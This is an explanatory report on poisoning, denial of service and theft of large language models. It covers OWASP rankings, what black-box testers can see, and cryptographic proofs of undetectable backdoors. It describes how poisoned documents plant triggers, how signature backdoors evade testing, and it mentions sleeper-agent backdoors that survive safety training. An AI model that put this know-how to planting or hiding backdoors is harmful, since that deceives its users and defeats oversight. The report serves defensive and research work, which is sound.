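# Training data poisoning, model denial of service and model theft as LLM risks outside black-box testing

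## The three attacks and what a black-box test can see

Training data poisoning, model denial of service and model theft are three kinds of attack on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Poisoning corrupts the text from which a model learns. Denial of service uses up the computing capacity needed to serve the model's users. Theft gives someone else a copy of the model, or of a good part of what it can do. The names come from the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list for developers by OWASP (2023), a software security non-profit. Later editions regroup the entries, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts its threats by the old names.

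A black-box tester can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, and so will miss most of what these attacks do. Carrying them out sometimes requires access inside the company that trains or runs the model, but quite often the attacker needs only a web page or an ordinary user account.

### From web page to answer

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, which uses a very large collection of text, mostly from the public web. The model is given a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to make the right token more likely next time. After billions or trillions of tokens, this produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

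Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), illustrates the stages with the pipeline for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. People write ideal answers, and the base model trains on them (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare alternative answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. NIST describes the web text as large in quantity and low in quality, and the human-written material as small in quantity and high in quality. A developer could in principle check the human-written material by hand, but there is too much web text for anyone to read.

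The finished weights are then stored as files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Servers load a copy and answer users through a chat window or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). Each request takes computing time, to process the prompt and to generate the reply token by token, and uses capacity that other customers also want. The context window, the maximum length of text that the model can handle at once, limits the size of a single request.

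Poisoning targets the pretraining or post-training data, possibly months before anyone uses the model. Denial of service targets the servers once the model is running. A thief can get at the model through its stored files or its public interface. NIST points out that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it. A company that rents a model may therefore have no view of the stages where somebody could have tampered with it.

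### The definitions of 2023

OWASP's contributors narrowed 43 proposed threats to a list of ten through repeated voting. Each of the three attacks got its own entry.

**Training data poisoning (LLM03)** is the manipulation of data used for pretraining, fine-tuning or making embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. OWASP classes it as an attack on integrity because it damages the model's ability to produce correct output. OWASP's examples also include a user who unwittingly feeds confidential material into a training process, which involves no attacker. Research on poisoning mostly concerns deliberate attacks, in which someone places or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as that person wants.

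**Model denial of service (LLM04)** covers any interaction with a model that uses an exceptionally large amount of resources, so that service gets worse for other users and the host's costs rise. An attacker might repeatedly send inputs that exceed the context window, or flood the service with inputs just short enough to fit inside it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an LLM-driven tool answering a user's harmless question reads a web page whose text leads it to request many more pages, so the attacker doesn't need to send a prompt.

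The phrase "denial of service" has a second meaning in this field. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses it for planted behaviour that makes a model produce gibberish. Under the 2023 definitions, that attack is poisoning, because it works through the training data and doesn't exhaust servers.

**Model theft (LLM10)** covers both weight theft and model extraction. In weight theft, an intruder breaks into the place where the model's files are stored, or an employee leaks them, and the thief gets the model itself. In model extraction, the attacker sends the model many chosen prompts and uses the answers to reconstruct its parameters or train an imitation. According to OWASP, extraction can produce a partial copy of an LLM but not a complete one. Engineers routinely train one model on another's outputs, which they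 call distillation, and this counts as extraction when the original model's owner has not allowed it.

### Kinds of access

Three kinds of access matter for these attacks. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is the ability to read the weights and internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text), and to run or alter the model freely. Inside access is access to the training data, training records, serving systems, logs and staff around the model. Intermediate arrangements, usually called grey-box, give an outsider some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

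Papers differ on whether white-box access includes the training data. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put the data under "outside-the-box" access instead, along with source code, documentation and deployment details. In their table of techniques, an evaluator with the full weights can fine-tune the model and study its internal mechanisms, but cannot evaluate its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count both weights and training data as white-box. Separating them is better for poisoning, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full white-box access but may know almost nothing about its training data.

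Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show why access matters. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document store, a malicious prompt, a model update or a weak check on transactions. Three parties investigate the incident, each with different access. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and records of the assistant's actions, but cannot inspect the model it rents. The company that made the model can check the behaviour against its fine-tuning data. A regulator that sees only inputs and outputs has to probe the system from outside, perhaps building a substitute model to experiment on, and its conclusion deserves less confidence.

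### What the test consists of

An evaluator with black-box access writes or borrows a set of prompts, sends them to the model and stores the replies. A program may then compare each reply with a known answer, or a person or another model may grade it. The overall score is usually a percentage. Because a model can give different replies to the same prompt, a careful evaluator sends each prompt several times. The evaluator may also record how long each reply took and how many tokens it contained.

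Some developers extend black-box access by letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning or test a variant without refusals and filters, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators with this access still can't see the weights or activations. Charnock and colleagues found that developers often gave external evaluators only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to work in. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

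Black-box tests are good evidence for many purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, because queries show how the system actually behaves, regardless of its documentation. If a model writes working attack code on request, a prompt will reveal it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and puts black-box work lasting a few weeks to a few months at the lowest. According to the paper, auditors at that level can find dangerous capabilities that standard methods reveal, but not undisclosed training runs, capabilities that take sophisticated effort to elicit, or anything deliberately concealed.

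A poisoned model contains a deliberately hidden behaviour, and the developer may know as little about it as the auditor. The behaviour is usually a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues use a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. To plant it, an attacker would add documents to the training data in which German text follows the trigger. Training treats these like any other documents and adjusts the weights to make German more likely after the trigger, with nothing to mark the adjustment as hostile.

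Three measurements describe how well a backdoor of this sort works:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model switches to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does not switch.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a similar but different string on which it does not switch.

An attacker wants all three at 100%, and the last two make the trigger hard for a tester to find. High clean accuracy means that ordinary prompts return ordinary answers. High near-trigger accuracy means that prompts close to the trigger do too, so the tester can't tell when they are close. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so evaluators rely on rules of thumb about which ones are relevant. A trigger can be a string that no sensible evaluator would consider relevant.

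### Five routes, two questions of access

There are five attack routes: two for poisoning, two for theft, and one for denial of service, which uses prompts that take a lot of compute to process. Each route raises two separate questions: what access the attacker needs, and what a black-box evaluator could notice.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What a black-box tester could observe |
|---|---|---|
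| Poisoned web pages | Ability to publish or change pages that end up in the pretraining data; no access to the model | The planted behaviour, if a test prompt happens to contain the trigger; otherwise normal answers |
| Tampered fine-tuning data | A hand in the supply of post-training data, for example as a contractor or employee | The same as for poisoned web pages |
| Costly prompts | Black-box access, or a place to put text that an LLM-driven tool will read | Slow replies, high token counts and errors on the tester's own requests; not the load on the servers, the effect on other users or the host's bill |
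| Extraction by queries | Black-box access, usually for a large number of queries | How much the interface gives away to the tester's own queries; nothing of anyone else's |
| Theft of stored weights | Inside access, through an intrusion, an insider or a leak | Nothing; the original goes on answering as before |

White-box access would fill only some of the gaps in the right-hand column. It lets an evaluator look for traces of a backdoor in the weights, but it cannot reveal whether the weights have been stolen, because copying a file does not change it. Evidence of theft has to come from elsewhere, such as the storage system's access logs, which OWASP advises model owners to monitor. An evaluator would need inside access to read those logs.

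As the middle column shows, an outsider can start three of the five routes, through poisoned web pages, costly prompts and extraction. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) rank attacks by the access each requires. They place training-time attacks at the far end, as needing white-box access to the model and its training data, and infer that the likely attacker is an insider or a state. That inference is reasonable for fine-tuning data but fails for pretraining, where they report finding no literature on backdoors. Souly and colleagues assume only that an attacker can alter a fixed number of training examples, and they cite earlier work which concluded that changing the public web for this purpose is practical. Verma and colleagues also discuss that work, whose method involves predicting when a snapshot of Wikipedia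 will capture a given page, and they think the planning and expertise it takes would require a state. They may be right about the skill needed, but the access involved is the ability to edit Wikipedia.

A backdoor attack also requires someone to present the trigger after training. So NIST, writing about predictive models such as image classifiers, says that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. With a chatbot on a public website, the attacker can easily meet the second requirement by typing the trigger.

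Three out of five is, if anything, a low count. Fine-tuning data often come from external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web. Some developers also fine-tune on datasets that anyone can contribute to, or on their users' input. OWASP warns about both practices, which let an outsider reach the post-training data too. That leaves weight theft as the only route that always requires internal access, and even then the thief may start as an outsider.

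So these attacks fall outside black-box testing more often because of what the evaluator can't see than because of the access the attacker needs. An attacker who overloads the service with prompts that use a lot of computation, or who extracts the model, may even have the same kind of account as the tester. The tester could send the same prompts and still not learn how close the servers came to failing, or whether another customer had spent the past month copying the model.

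## How security frameworks and test studies place the three attacks

OWASP's 2023 list had separate entries for poisoning, denial of service and model theft. In the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, OWASP kept a separate entry for poisoning under a new name, moved denial of service into a broader entry called Unbounded Consumption, and dropped the model theft heading. The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, keeps the 2025 headings but changes their order.

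| Attack | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 3rd, Training Data Poisoning | 4th, Data and Model Poisoning | 5th, Data and Model Poisoning |
| Denial of service | 4th, Model Denial of Service | 10th, Unbounded Consumption | 6th, Unbounded Consumption |
| Extraction by queries | 10th, Model Theft | Part of Unbounded Consumption | Part of Unbounded Consumption |
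| Theft of stored weights | 10th, Model Theft | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |

### Where model theft went

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* concerns applications that let users run a model as much as they like. The argument for merging denial of service and model theft into this entry is that attackers who want to crash a service, run up its bill or clone its model all exploit this weakness. Four of the entry's seven examples are about load or cost, including "denial of wallet", in which an attacker sends so many requests to a pay-per-use service that the owner can't afford the bill. The other three are about theft: collecting answers to rebuild part of a model, using answers to train a rival model, and recovering weights or design details through a side channel (an indirect leak of information).

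The merger makes sense for some defences. A cap on requests per user, for example, slows down both kinds of attacker. But other measures that OWASP recommends help against only one of them. A timeout cuts off a request that needs a lot of computing time, but it has little effect on a copier whose requests are short and ordinary. Hiding the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens makes copying harder but saves no computing time. A company that watches only for heavy load could miss a copier who spreads the queries over several months and many accounts.

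Theft of stored weights fits the new entry even less well, because a thief who copies the files doesn't need to query the model. None of the seven examples describes this kind of theft. It now appears only in the advice to restrict access to model repositories and in the reading list, which includes an account of how Meta's LLaMA model leaked. A developer who used the ten headings as a checklist could easily overlook it.

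OWASP renamed its poisoning entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* but kept essentially the same opening definition as in 2023. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the latest edition adds the subversion of fine-tuning. The entry partly overlaps with the one on supply chains, which, as SC Media describes it, includes poisoned or tampered third-party models and datasets. So if a company downloads a model that somebody has already poisoned, the case could reasonably go under either entry.

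### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

Practitioners' votes decided the earlier rankings. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that his team then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. Of these records, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to categorise. The vote makes up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one-quarter. Invicti, whose article quotes the OWASP document at length, gives the same figures.

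The project leaders chose the weights deliberately. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes them calling the list a consensus product and saying that one noisy year of data shouldn't overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

The vote and the incident data disagreed most about prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection, in which text given to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, came first in the vote and stayed first in the ranking, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom and the incident data placed it near the top, but it rose only from ninth to seventh. The ranking therefore mostly reflects what practitioners worry about, adjusted slightly for how often people report each problem. It does not estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage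 it would do.

The same caution applies to the changes in rank of the two relevant entries. Excessive agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs) rose from sixth to third, which pushed supply chain risks and poisoning down one place each. Poisoning's lower rank doesn't mean that it has become rarer or easier to stop.

Unbounded consumption rose four places because practitioners now give more weight to exhausted resources and high bills, according to Help Net Security. Their concern is justified because many applications now use agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with the help of other software. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, including calls to outside services and retries of failed steps. An attacker can therefore trigger a lot of expensive computation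 at almost no cost. Invicti reports that OWASP now recommends spending caps, token-based controls and automatic cut-offs for agents, because counting requests is no longer enough.

The definition of unbounded consumption still includes model cloning, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* shows. But the entry rose for reasons of cost, so its higher rank is weak evidence that cloning has become more common.

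### Undiscovered poisoning and the incident count

A poisoning attack can appear in OWASP's data only if someone notices a model behaving oddly, traces the behaviour to the training data, and reports it to a public database in enough detail for a classifier to recognise it. A backdoor is unlikely to be noticed, because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Even then, the user may see only a wrong answer, and a report of it could be classified as misinformation. Tracing the cause usually requires training records that only the developer has.

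Denial of service is much easier for its victim to notice than poisoning, since the servers slow down or the bill goes up. Stolen weights may turn up online. Extraction leaves traces in the owner's logs, although someone has to look for them and recognise the pattern. Companies may still decide not to disclose these attacks, so the public count is probably too low for them as well. A developer whose model has been poisoned may not report it because it doesn't know that anything happened.

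OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, partly because a team can log the attempts it blocks and see that the threat is larger than the public record suggests. Applying the same explanation to poisoning would require similar evidence. A developer can count the suspicious documents it removes from a training set, but not the ones it misses. A low count of poisoning incidents could mean that the defences work, that few people attempt the attack, or that nobody has found the successful cases.

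Giving the vote three times the weight of the data doesn't solve this problem, because the voters haven't seen the undiscovered cases either. They can draw on published experiments, which show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often attackers do it.

### When an attack happens and what it damages

The 2026 edition also includes a diagram that arranges the ten risks in three rings. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the outer ring holds the ways into a system, including poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, such as an agent with too much freedom to act, and the centre holds the final harms, including resource consumption. Poisoning and resource consumption are therefore different kinds of risk, although they rank fifth and sixth. An attacker could combine them by poisoning a model so that it writes extremely long replies. Model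 cloning fits the diagram badly because the main loss is the model's secrecy, not the computing time the attacker used.

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate and more technical guide to AI security from the same organisation, handles this better by separating the stage of an attack from its effect. An attack can come at one of three stages, during the model's development, through its inputs and outputs in use, or against the running system itself. The attacker may aim to disclose something secret, deceive users or disrupt the service. Theft always counts as disclosure, but it can happen at any stage. The August 2025 copy has separate headings for theft through use, leaks of the model's parameters during development, and direct theft from a running system.

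This scheme places poisoning mainly in development, although it also has a heading for tampering with a model already in service. Denial of service belongs to the stage of use. OWASP's *2. Input threats*, in the 2026 version of the guide, lists "AI resource exhaustion" on the same page as model exfiltration. This scheme is the most helpful of OWASP's classifications for planning a test, because a black-box tester works only at the stage of use and so can imitate the attacks listed there but not those that happen during development or inside the running system.

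NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, also sorts them by stage, as well as by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning can harm a model's integrity or its availability. NIST classes inputs designed to waste energy or time as attacks on availability, and model extraction as a breach of privacy. The section on capabilities is useful here because it separates control of training data, control of the model and the ability to send queries, any of which an attacker may have without the others.

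MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step of an intrusion. Under exfiltration, it lists copying a model through its query interface (extraction) separately from stealing it by ordinary hacking (weight theft). OWASP's headings no longer separate the two. ATLAS puts denial of service and running up a victim's costs under impact.

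The 2026 list has an appendix that matches its ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti names all nine, which include ATLAS and two NIST documents but not AI 100-2.

### Insiders and people with web pages

Poisoning is classified as a development-time attack because it takes effect during development, but the attacker need not work for the developer or break into its systems. In NIST's terms, an outsider who publishes a poisoned web page controls a very small part of the training data and has no control over the model. The classification can suggest that the attacker needs inside access, and Verma and colleagues similarly inferred an insider or a state.

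The difference matters when a developer chooses its defences. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* recommends securing the infrastructure on which a company develops its models, including its stored training data and model parameters. This makes it harder for an employee or intruder to alter a dataset, but it doesn't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the developer collected it. To catch such a page, the developer would have to check the content of the data, and the AI Exchange also recommends data quality control.

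### Why testers leave these attacks out

*aiXamine* (2025), a platform for black-box tests of language models, groups its tests under eight headings, such as code security, hallucination and excessive refusal. None of the eight is poisoning, denial of service or model theft. Common testing tools have a similar bias. The testing chapter of the AI Exchange lists PyRIT, Garak and Promptfoo, among others, for generative AI, and these three work mainly by sending prompts and examining the replies.

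Lack of access to training data and storage logs is the most obvious reason for such gaps, but for some of these attacks it isn't the main one.

A tester with an ordinary account could try to overload or copy a commercial model, but providers' terms commonly forbid disrupting the service or using its outputs to build a competing model. A realistic overload test might also slow the service for paying customers. Similarly, a tester who planted harmful pages on the public web to study poisoning could contaminate the models of several companies that never agreed to take part. Researchers can avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on their own machines. They then learn how that model and their own server respond, but not whether a commercial provider's limits and monitoring would have stopped the attacks.

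Poisoning and extraction are also expensive to test. Testing directly whether poisoned pages affect pretraining requires pretraining a model on them, and studying how the effect changes with model size requires pretraining several. Extraction can take a very large number of paid queries, and training the copy adds to the cost. A benchmark that compares dozens of finished models on the same few thousand prompts is far cheaper.

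Poisoning tests also need a clean model for comparison. In a laboratory, researchers can train two models the same way, add poisoned documents to only one training set, and compare the results. Someone testing a finished commercial model almost never has a clean version to compare it with. An older release won't do, because the developer will have changed many other things since then, and it may contain the same poison. Without a clean version, the tester can't easily tell whether a strange answer comes from poisoning or is an ordinary mistake.

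## Mathematical limits on finding a hidden trigger by querying

A tester with only black-box access to a finished model can use simple probability to calculate how many random prompts it would take to find a backdoor. When the tester chooses prompts cleverly, the limits come from cryptography, and some backdoors can't be found with any feasible number of prompts, even on a large budget.

### Random prompts and the rule of three

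Let p be the probability that a single test prompt contains the trigger. A prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and the tester sends 100,000 prompts, the backdoored model has about a 90% chance of passing the test. This assumes that the backdoor always fires when triggered and that the tester recognises the result. If either assumption fails, detection is even less likely.

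| Share of test prompts containing the trigger | Chance that 100,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 90% | About 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 99.99% | About 3 billion |

In practice the tester doesn't know p and can only estimate an upper limit for it from n prompts without a failure. The usual limit is the value of p at which such a run would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

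This is the rule of three. Drug safety specialists also use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After 100,000 clean prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3 in 100,000. This is true in the example, but the limit is thirty times the real rate. The test also can't show how rare a very rare behaviour is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the observed rate is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

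A bigger problem is that p, the chance that a query sets off the hidden behavior, depends on the tester's prompts as well as on the model. A drug trial's upper limit on the rate of a side effect also applies to patients who resemble those in the trial. A limit from testing a model may not apply once the model is in use, because an attacker can choose a trigger that is rare in test prompts but common in real ones.

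Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a tester who sends m random prompts to a model that may be safe or backdoored, then estimates the average harm it will do in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the estimate will be off by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on average. Here ε is the probability of the trigger in a test prompt, δ is its probability in use, and L is the difference in average harm between triggered and untriggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε at one in a million, m at 100,000, and δ and L both at 1, the error is at least about 0.23. The rule of three, applied to a run of the same size with no harmful outputs, gives 0.00003. Both figures are correct, but the second applies only to prompts like the tester's.

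Extrapolating from test queries may not help much either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures at a larger scale. This method suits failures that become gradually more likely across a range of prompts. A well-made backdoor need not make the bad output any more likely on ordinary prompts, so there may be no trend to extrapolate.

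A good tester would also follow up odd replies instead of sending prompts at random. Srivastava analyses this case for triggers that a random mathematical function scatters among all possible inputs. However the tester chooses the next prompt, it has the same probability ε of being a trigger, so m prompts find one with probability at most mε. In the running example that is 10%, no better than random prompts. Real triggers are rarely scattered so evenly, and a tester may guess well. But ordinary users would rarely hit a scattered trigger either, so an attacker who wants to cause harm at will needs a secret way of producing triggers.

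### A backdoor behind a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a hidden trigger into a model. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plans to tell applicants, for a fee, which small details to change to guarantee approval, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank can test the model on as many applications as it likes.

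A simple version uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers that make up an application into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. In each group, the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all n results match the pattern, the network replaces its normal answer with the one the attacker wants. Someone who doesn't know the pattern has a 2^−n chance of matching it, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10^30. The attacker can make any application match by flipping the signs of at most n numbers. But anyone who reads the network can find the pattern, as can anyone with a large enough set of triggered applications.

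Digital signatures fix the second weakness. A signature scheme has a secret key that signs messages and a public key that checks signatures but can't produce them. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, one bit of the message sets the answer. Otherwise, the model gives the original model's answer. The attacker signs an application with the secret key and hides the signature in details that nobody looks at. Neural networks can check signatures because they can compute any Boolean circuit (a combination of simple logical operations).

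A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient algorithm that queries the model is almost exactly as likely to flag an honestly trained model as a backdoored one, even if it chooses each query based on earlier replies. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n now sets the length of the keys. "Almost exactly" means that the difference in probability shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. The signature construction meets this definition because the two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and finding one without the secret key would amount to forgery.

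The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls their existence the minimal cryptographic assumption. An examiner with unlimited computing time could still try every possible signature.

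The construction would also make an attack harder to investigate afterward. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so a bank that caught one fraudulent application couldn't use it to produce another. They also show that further training might not remove the backdoor, because any network can be rewritten to give the same answers while gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change its weights.

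### Examiners who can read the weights

White-box access would only partly help against the signature backdoor. The examiner might well notice the signature-checking machinery in the network, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it, but still couldn't find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. White-box access would help more against a related construction by Srivastava, in which the model misbehaves when one half of the input equals a one-way function of the other half. Anyone who can extract the function from the weights can build a trigger by choosing any value for the second half and applying the function to get the first.

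Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result, for a much narrower class of models, that covers examiners who see the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Their main example, random Fourier features, is a network with one hidden layer. Training fills that layer with random numbers from a bell curve, leaves them fixed, and learns only how to combine the layer's outputs. The attacker runs this procedure faithfully on the client's data but supplies doctored random numbers, which follow a repeating pattern along one secret direction. Shifting an input in that direction flips the sign of all the layer's outputs, and therefore the model's answer.

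Distinguishing doctored numbers from genuine ones would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers expect to be difficult even for quantum computers. Unlike in the signature version, the difference between a triggered input and the original is the key itself, so one captured example is enough to trigger the backdoor on any other input. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working implementation.

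Later papers extend the white-box result to networks that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a small structured change to some of the weights of trained image classifiers and cover it with random noise. Under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from a copy with only the noise. An examiner who has the original file could see that someone had changed the weights, but not whether the change included a backdoor. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer who knew the clean model's score might notice.

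For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a white-box proof that relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes such constructions as far from practical. The proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model scrambled in the same way, but developers who release open weights don't normally scramble them, so a scrambled model would probably arouse suspicion.

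Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues used a more direct method in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). According to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, they compile cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current LLMs. "Unelicitable" means that even someone with the weights can't find an input that sets off the planted behaviour. The backdoor isn't necessarily undetectable, since an examiner might notice an odd structure in the weights without being able to activate it. But it is a problem for the many detection methods that work backwards from the model to a trigger.

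### Defences that don't search for the trigger

One response to these results is to check each input as it arrives instead of searching for the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game. The attacker picks a clean function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then picks a backdoored function that disagrees with the clean one on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it might pick two functions that were mirror images of each other, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one clean.

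The defender in this game can read the whole model, and wins whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the function's class from examples. The defender can lose on circuits in general if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Neural networks can compute any circuit, so the defender has no guarantee of winning on networks in general.

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers, which cancels the effect of a small trigger. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that some backdoors can be removed using queries alone. Their methods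 require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function of the input. That may hold for some prediction tasks, but there is little reason to expect it of open-ended text.

### Constructed and learned backdoors

The cryptographic proofs assume an attacker who trains the model, tampers with its random numbers or edits its weights, as a dishonest supplier of downloadable models or an insider could. They don't cover someone who poisons web pages, because that attacker can only supply examples, and ordinary training has to learn the backdoor from them.

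Kaneko argues that poisoning can't give a backdoor one kind of cryptographic strength, a trigger rule too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. The argument assumes that the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through labelled examples, some with the planted response and some without. If training on these examples installs the backdoor, then training has learned the rule, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training.

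Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, to give a fixed reply to certain sequences of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add them up and check the remainder after division. With 10,000 training triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy under the easy rule, and a defender's models trained on as many labelled examples reached 85–93%. Under the hard rule, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

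Kaneko's theorem is of little use to a black-box tester. It assumes a defender who can read the weights and already has labelled examples of triggers, which are what the tester is looking for. It concerns reconstructing the rule, and Kaneko says that detecting a backdoor or finding a single trigger is a separate problem. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key.

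A trigger that a model learns easily can still be very hard to guess. A model may need only a modest number of examples to learn a backdoor that fires on one string of ten random lowercase letters and digits, but there are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings. If the model responded only to that exact string, a tester guessing blindly would have almost no chance of finding it, just as with random prompts.

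However, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will respond only to the exact trigger. It might respond to half of the string, or become slightly more likely to give the planted reply when a prompt comes close. A tester could follow such clues towards the trigger. The signature construction gives no such clues, because an almost valid signature has no more effect than a random string. No comparable proof exists for backdoors learned from poisoned text, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much these backdoors reveal about their triggers.

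## Laboratory experiments that poison training data

Researchers who plant their own backdoor know its trigger, so they can measure how reliably it works and how much it reveals. Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that 100 poisoned examples in instruction tuning could make a model treat chosen words as negative. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that a backdoor fine-tuned into a model could survive later safety training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data.

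### 250 poisoned documents

If an attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models require more poisoned text because they train on more data. At 0.1%, poisoning a trillion tokens takes a billion tokens of poison. Souly and colleagues asked whether the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage or only a certain number of documents.

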